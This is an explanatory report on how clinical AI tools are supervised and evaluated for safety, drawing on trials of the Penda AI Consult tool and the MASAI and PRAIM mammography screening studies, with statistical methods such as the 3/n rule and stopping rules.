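Two patients died, one in each group. One was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen in the AI Consult group. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the first month, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the comparison group. The tool also produced red alerts for this patient, but it was running silently and did not show them to anyone.

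The second death illustrates the danger of hiding warnings from clinicians in silent trials. Penda's reviewers thought both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, since more than a third of visits were ending with a red alert.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

The 2025 study found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later, and fewer than 40% of them answered the follow-up call. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which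 included death and unresolved symptoms.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead, because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Adjustment was reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the other. Still, the result is not firm evidence of a benefit, because it changed direction after adjustment.

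Expert reviewers again gave higher ratings to records written with the tool, for both diagnosis and treatment plan. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, announced the result under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. However, the trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics, the incorrect use of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. These findings support the suspicion that the tool improves notes more than care, although some of the comparisons involved few patients.

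Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and clearly so in 11. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Because the advice was neutral or worse in only 82 of the 1,000 cases, at least 634 of these unjustified decisions were responses to acceptable advice, which the clinician presumably did not follow fully. Clinicians at Penda therefore failed to fully follow good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

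Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, six of which were deaths, to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failure is rare in primary care. A harm of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

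### Delay, cost and coverage

| | Therabot | AMIE | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to see the output | Participant | Patient and supervising doctor together | Clinician |
| When a person can step in | After the message is sent | During the chat and immediately afterwards | Before treatment |
| Coverage | All responses | All conversations | Red alerts always; yellow if the clinician opens them |
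| Main cost | Staff to monitor messages and call participants | One doctor for every conversation | 4 US cents per patient for the model, plus the clinician's time |
| Main weakness | Harm can come first | Too expensive to expand | Depends on the clinician to spot bad advice |

AMIE's arrangement gives the best protection to a patient who is talking directly to a chatbot, but it takes a lot of doctors' time. If each conversation and the discussion afterwards took 30 minutes, supervising one conversation for each of the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits would have taken 726 hours. That is too much for a chatbot meant to relieve a shortage of doctors. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen, and about 7% of those enrolled could not complete the study because of device problems.

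A physician must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the company Alan Health, within 15 minutes, according to Brodeur and colleagues. This lets one physician cover several conversations, and a patient who gets bad advice will usually hear about it within the hour. The delay is short enough for correcting advice about a rash but may be too long when a patient has chest pain.

Another option is to hold back the risky part of the output. In an earlier simulation, AMIE only asked questions and sent its diagnosis and plan to a doctor, who decided what to tell the patient. The doctor can catch a wrong diagnosis before it reaches the patient, and reviewing a finished case takes less time than watching a conversation. But the patient has to wait, and the chatbot still needs a way to respond at once if someone mentions crushing chest pain during routine questions.

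AI Consult needs by far the fewest extra resources of the three, partly because the clinician was going to see the patient anyway. The main one is probably the clinician's time, which is hard to estimate. In the 2025 study, visits were more than three minutes longer with the tool, but in the randomised trial the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

### Reducing supervision in steps

The developer of a chatbot like AMIE will eventually want fewer doctors watching it. The absence of safety stops is not enough to justify this, because the conversations may have been safe or the supervisors may have been slow to interrupt. To find out which, researchers can stage chats that contain dangerous replies, with actors as patients, and count how many the supervisors catch. A second doctor can also read real transcripts and mark any point where they would have stepped in. Three physicians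 rated each Boston transcript afterwards, but they were rating the quality of the communication.

The developer then needs to measure the error rate over enough conversations. To support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 contains a serious error, it would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without one. At the Boston clinic's pace, that would take more than 17 years, so a developer would have to either recruit many clinics, or make a weaker claim and keep more of the supervision.

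Those conversations have to include the kinds of patients who will use the system. AMIE's record does not cover pregnant women, people with mental health problems or emergencies. Researchers could reduce supervision first for adults with minor complaints, while a doctor continues to supervise conversations with everyone else.

Any automated alert meant to replace human readers should first run alongside them, so that researchers can count the crises it misses. The team also needs to test the response to an alert, for example by sending a staged crisis message at 3 a.m. and timing how long a trained person takes to contact the user.

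A reasonable sequence would start with one doctor watching each conversation. Next, one doctor could watch several conversations at once, with the software holding back any reply it flags until the doctor approves it. After that, staff could read every conversation within a few hours. Finally, they would read only the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. The team should decide in advance how many errors, and how severe, would send the system back a step.

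Reviewing a sample of conversations can easily miss serious errors when they are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations a week and staff read a random 100. If a fault causes a serious error in one conversation out of 100, the staff have a 63% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. If the fault affects one in 1,000, they will typically need many weeks to find it.

Supervision should also become closer again when the model changes, even if the developer expects the new one to be better. AMIE's model changed halfway through its study, and Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy. Penda could run a new model silently and compare its alerts with the current model's before any clinician saw them. A chatbot that talks to patients can't be tested this way, because the patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply. A new version therefore needs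 live supervision again for its first conversations.

Reducing supervision of AI Consult would mean letting the model order tests or drugs without a clinician's agreement. The trial's figures suggest how many errors this could cause. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If 35% of them produced one red alert each, a rough estimate based on the 2025 study, and 4.2% of those alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, the clinics would receive nearly 6,000 such alerts a year, about 1,500 of them clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians can now reject each one. Before removing that check, Penda would need to know how many bad alerts clinicians actually stop, and show that another safeguard would stop as many.

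## Breast screening in Sweden: a safety analysis midway through a trial

Breast screening programmes also have to decide whether they can safely remove a human check, in their case the second radiologist. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), but many countries have too few radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether one radiologist is enough when an AI system gives a mammogram a low risk score.

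*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported a planned safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

### One reader or two

Women aged 40 to 80 came for routine screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 0.2% opted out of the trial. After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's image system randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups.

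In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The second could see the first's assessment, as is usual in the region. The AI system never analysed these mammograms, so there were no hidden AI warnings, which are a problem in silent trials.

In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after viewing the images without the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and radiologists always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests.

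| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |
| No score | 306 | Two | 0 | – |

The score clearly assigned the second radiologist to the exams that contained most of the detectable cancers, but the table can't show how many cancers the single readers missed.

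Two readers examined the mammograms of the 306 women without a score, as under the old procedure. This fallback added about 300 readings among 40,000 women, and none of the women had to travel or wait for a specialist, unlike the patients in Thailand whose photographs were rejected. It works only if the software sends mammograms without a score to the list for double reading. If the software treated a missing score as a low one, a technical fault would remove the second reader without anyone noticing.

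Radiologists also overrode the system often. It flagged 490 women as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301. The safety analysis does not report how many of those 301 later turned out to have cancer, so it can't show how many of the overrides were mistakes.

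Earlier experiments had shown that wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists reading mammograms. Lång and colleagues tried to use this influence to improve screening. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to miss cancer. Because the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, they concluded that the scores caused no harmful automation bias. However, that rate doesn't measure how often a low score led radiologists to overlook a cancer. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may come to rely on the system too much over time.

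### The check at 80,000 women

A single reader might find fewer cancers, so the researchers set a minimum acceptable detection rate for the AI group. The screening programme had found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women before the trial, and the researchers could halt the trial if the AI group's rate fell to 3 per 1,000.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 39,996 | 40,024 |
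| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 6.1 (5.4 to 6.9) | 5.1 (4.4 to 5.8) |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The AI group was well above the limit, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings, so the trial continued. The increase in cancers found was not quite statistically significant at this stage (p = 0.052).

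The result is reassuring, but the limit was very lenient. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reader. By that estimate, removing the second reader for all women, without adding AI, would have reduced detection from 5 to about 4.6 per 1,000. The trial's limit allowed a drop more than four times as large. It could catch a severe failure, such as software that gave most cancers a low score, but not the loss of one cancer in five. A limit based on the difference between the two groups would have been stricter.

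The check also came late. The team extracted the data six weeks after enrolling the 80,000th woman and had a preliminary analysis about a week later. If enrolment continued at a steady pace, about 85% of the trial's eventual participants had been screened by then. At the limit of 3 per 1,000, radiologists would already have missed about 80 cancers in the AI group that they would normally have found.

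Lång and colleagues calculated that they needed 80,000 women for this analysis, but by the usual approximation, about 33,000 would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 3 cancers found per 1,000 women. If detection had fallen that far, an extra check at that point, about six months into the trial, could have limited the number of missed cancers to about 33.

The researchers had a faster warning sign in the overall recall rate, which they monitored throughout the trial to make sure it did not fall below the clinic's earlier average of 2.1%. A sudden fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. But if the figure combined both groups, a fall in the AI group alone would have lowered it by only half as much. The rate could also have stayed the same while radiologists recalled the wrong women.

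### Cancers between screening rounds

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a screening that did not find them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Some were not visible on the earlier mammogram, but in 20% to 30% of cases, reviewers who re-examine that mammogram see highly suspicious signs. Interval cancers are therefore the best measure of harm from missed cancers, but researchers have to wait two years to count them.

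The final analysis covered 105,915 women. The ecancer article *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the cancer counts behind the published rates.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
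| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would accept, called the margin, and the new method passes only if the whole confidence interval is better than the margin. An ordinary trial looks for a difference between the methods, but failing to find one is weak evidence that they perform equally well, because a small trial often misses a real difference.

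The non-inferiority margin in MASAI was a ratio of 1.20, meaning 20% more interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below the margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority. With half as many women, the same ratio would have had an upper limit of about 1.33, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority.

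Lång and colleagues set the margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, which is a value judgement as well as a statistical choice. At the control group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women. Some women might consider that too many in exchange for fewer readings, especially if nobody had asked for their views.

ecancer reports that AI reduced the rate of later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best estimate, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the reduction was not significant, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not designed to have enough statistical power to show superiority. The fair conclusion is that AI-supported screening is unlikely to be much worse and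 may be better.

Sensitivity, the share of all recorded cancers that screening found, was significantly higher statistically in the AI group, but the difference is hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 and the other group 355. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

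In the extreme case where all 65 extra cancers were harmless, excluding them would reduce the AI group's sensitivity to about 77%. The safety analysis gave some reason for concern, since radiologists found 60 in situ cancers (abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without it. The trial's safety limit could only show whether screening found too few cancers, not whether it led to too much treatment.

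The results also come from one reading centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* warns that results from such studies may not apply to other equipment. The radiologists in MASAI were moderately to highly experienced, so a clinic with less experienced radiologists should be more careful about letting them read alone.

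### The German safety net

In Germany, two radiologists still read each mammogram, and an alert gave them a second chance to spot a cancer. The PRAIM study of this system, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), included 461,818 women at 12 screening sites.

The software labelled 57% of mammograms "normal" and about 1.5% highly suspicious. It alerted the radiologist to a suspicious mammogram only if the radiologist had judged it unsuspicious. This "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change or keep the decision. The design applies the idea of deciding before seeing the advice, at least for the most suspicious images.

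| Step in the AI group of 260,739 women | Number |
|---|---|
| Software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

One in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, a much higher rate than for most medical warnings. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That is probably true of many, but a second radiologist also read every mammogram and may have suspected some of the same cancers.

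Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half. How often they were right is not yet known and cannot be worked out from the number of accepted alerts. That depends on how many of the women whose alerts were rejected develop cancer over the next two or three years. If few do, the rejections spared hundreds of healthy women further tests, but if many do, the radiologists were overriding good advice.

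The "normal" label carries the opposite risk, that a radiologist will look less carefully. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal and 30 seconds on one with no label. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms labelled normal, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or one in about 4,300. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36. The difference could be due to chance or to which mammograms radiologists chose to read with AI, but we would also expect it if the label made them miss a few cancers. The possible loss of 16 cancers is small compared with the 204 found after alerts.

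PRAIM was not randomised, which makes its overall result less certain than MASAI's. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for mammograms labelled normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked some useful features. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. After adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment is reasonable and held up in several checks, but it accounts for more than half of the adjusted difference.

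### The 3/n rule

Few pilots have 100,000 participants, or even 1,000. If a small pilot ends without any serious harm, researchers may still be wrong to call the system safe. A short calculation shows how much risk could remain.

If each participant has a risk p of being harmed, the chance that none of n participants is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

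(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 participants and no harm, the risk could still be as high as 1%. If a hospital then used the system on 50,000 patients a year, up to 500 of them could be harmed. The approximation works well for more than about 30 participants. If one participant is harmed, the upper limit on the risk rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of participants, or 1.6% for 300 people.

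The 3% limit for Google's AMIE, after 100 conversations without a safety stop, comes from this rule. The rule also works for time. The 2016 trial of Medtronic's insulin system covered about 25 person-years of automatic dosing without severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Dividing 3 by 25 gives 0.12, so the result is compatible with up to 12 such episodes a year among 100 users.

These limits are optimistic because they hold only if the researchers would have noticed every harm, later users resemble the participants, and harms are independent. If 300 participants all use one server, a fault in it could harm many of them at once, and three months without a recorded harm is weak evidence that such a fault won't occur.

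The rule also applies only to harms that would not have happened anyway. Missed cancers occur with or without AI, so a pilot has to compare rates. Among 300 women screened in the usual way, the expected number of interval cancers is about 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is 59%. If AI doubled the rate, that chance would still be 35%. A pilot of this size can test whether the score appears on the right screen and whether the fallback works, but it provides almost no information about interval cancers.

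### Stopping rules and safety committees

A stopping rule uses such limits to decide whether to stop a study. Suppose the researchers and the ethics board would accept a 1% risk of a serious but treatable harm in a pilot of 300 people. They plan to count the harms after every 100 participants and stop if there would be less than a 5% chance of a count that high at a true risk of 1%.

| Participants so far | Stop if this many are harmed | Chance of this many or more if the risk is 1% | Chance of this many or more if the risk is 5% |
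|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 74% |
| 200 | 6 | 2% | 94% |
| 300 | 7 | 3% | Over 99% |

The rule will probably stop a system with a 5% risk after the first 100 participants, and will rarely stop one with a 1% risk. It is much less reliable at a 3% risk, when there is only a 35% chance that four or more of those participants will be harmed. Checking more often would catch problems sooner, but each check adds another chance of stopping a safe system by bad luck, so the researchers would need slightly higher limits.

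The pilot should pause after the first death that the system may have caused, until someone has established what happened. Waiting for a fourth would be indefensible. Technical faults don't need a statistical limit either. If the kidney model in Toronto had been live, flagging every child would have been reason enough to switch it off.

The researchers also have to choose an outcome they can measure in time. MASAI based its stopping rule on the number of cancers found at screening, which was available within weeks but could not show whether the extra cancers mattered. It could not use interval cancers, because the last results would arrive two years after the last woman's screening.

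Many large trials give these decisions to a committee of clinicians and statisticians who have no part in running the study. The committee sees the results for each group, while the researchers usually do not. This protects participants from investigators who want their system to succeed, and prevents early results from changing how staff treat people. The committee can also use the limits to decide when to expand a pilot. If the first 30 participants suffer no serious harm, the risk could still be about 10%, so the committee might allow 100 participants but not 1,000.

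Lång and colleagues describe an internal report that informed the decision to continue MASAI, but they do not mention an independent safety committee. The result was so far above the limit that a committee would almost certainly have made the same decision. A committee might have been more useful earlier, when it could have asked why the limit was so low and why the check came so late in the trial.

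A small pilot may not need a full committee, but it needs at least one qualified person outside the team who receives the counts and can pause the study. The protocol should include that person's powers and any legal duty to suspend the study.

### Guidelines on reporting errors and overrides

Other hospitals can learn from a pilot's errors only if the researchers publish them. DECIDE-AI, the guideline for small live studies by Vasey and colleagues, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reproduce the full list. Under the items on errors and overrides, researchers should report:

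- how they defined and identified significant errors and malfunctions
- how they identified, analysed and minimised risks to patients
- each significant error in the system's recommendations, the software or hardware, or the users' actions, with its frequency, apparent cause, effect on care and whether anyone could correct it
- any harm to patients, including indirect harm
- how often users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its advice, and when the advice changed their minds
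- any changes to the system during the study

Two other guidelines apply to larger trials, SPIRIT-AI to the protocol and CONSORT-AI to the published results. They require researchers to describe how they will identify and analyse the system's errors and later report what they found, or to justify not doing so. Both also cover how the system's output contributes to decisions, but neither has an item specifically on overrides, so a trial could follow both and still not report how often people rejected the system's advice.

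Researchers often leave these things out. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI guideline. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. Nine of the studies were published before the guideline, but none of the other ten cited it.

The evidence from primary care is worse. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which clinicians used an AI system with real patients. Only two had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and they mostly relied on patients to report side effects, which would be a poor way to discover that the AI had given wrong advice. Three reported errors or malfunctions, including unreadable eye photographs and a depression tool that compared questionnaire scores incorrectly. None of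 the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overrode it.

The search for that review ended in June 2025, so it does not include the later randomised trial at Penda, which did report how clinicians responded to red alerts. Some of the 11 teams may also have monitored harms without publishing the results, but readers can't tell whether a team looked for harm and found none or never looked. The 3/n rule is valid only in the first case. If 300 people took part and nobody checked them for harm, n is zero and the study sets no limit on the risk.

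The guidance is part of the problem. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina (2026) found that only about a quarter of 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on medical AI covered human oversight, so a researcher could follow most of them without considering whether anyone corrected the system's mistakes.

Journals and ethics boards could ask for a table like PRAIM's, showing how many warnings the system produced and how many were seen, accepted and correct. The table should also have a row for what happened to patients whose warnings were rejected. PRAIM's researchers plan to follow up these women. Researchers who want to do the same in a pilot need to arrange the follow-up and permission to use the records before they enrol anyone.
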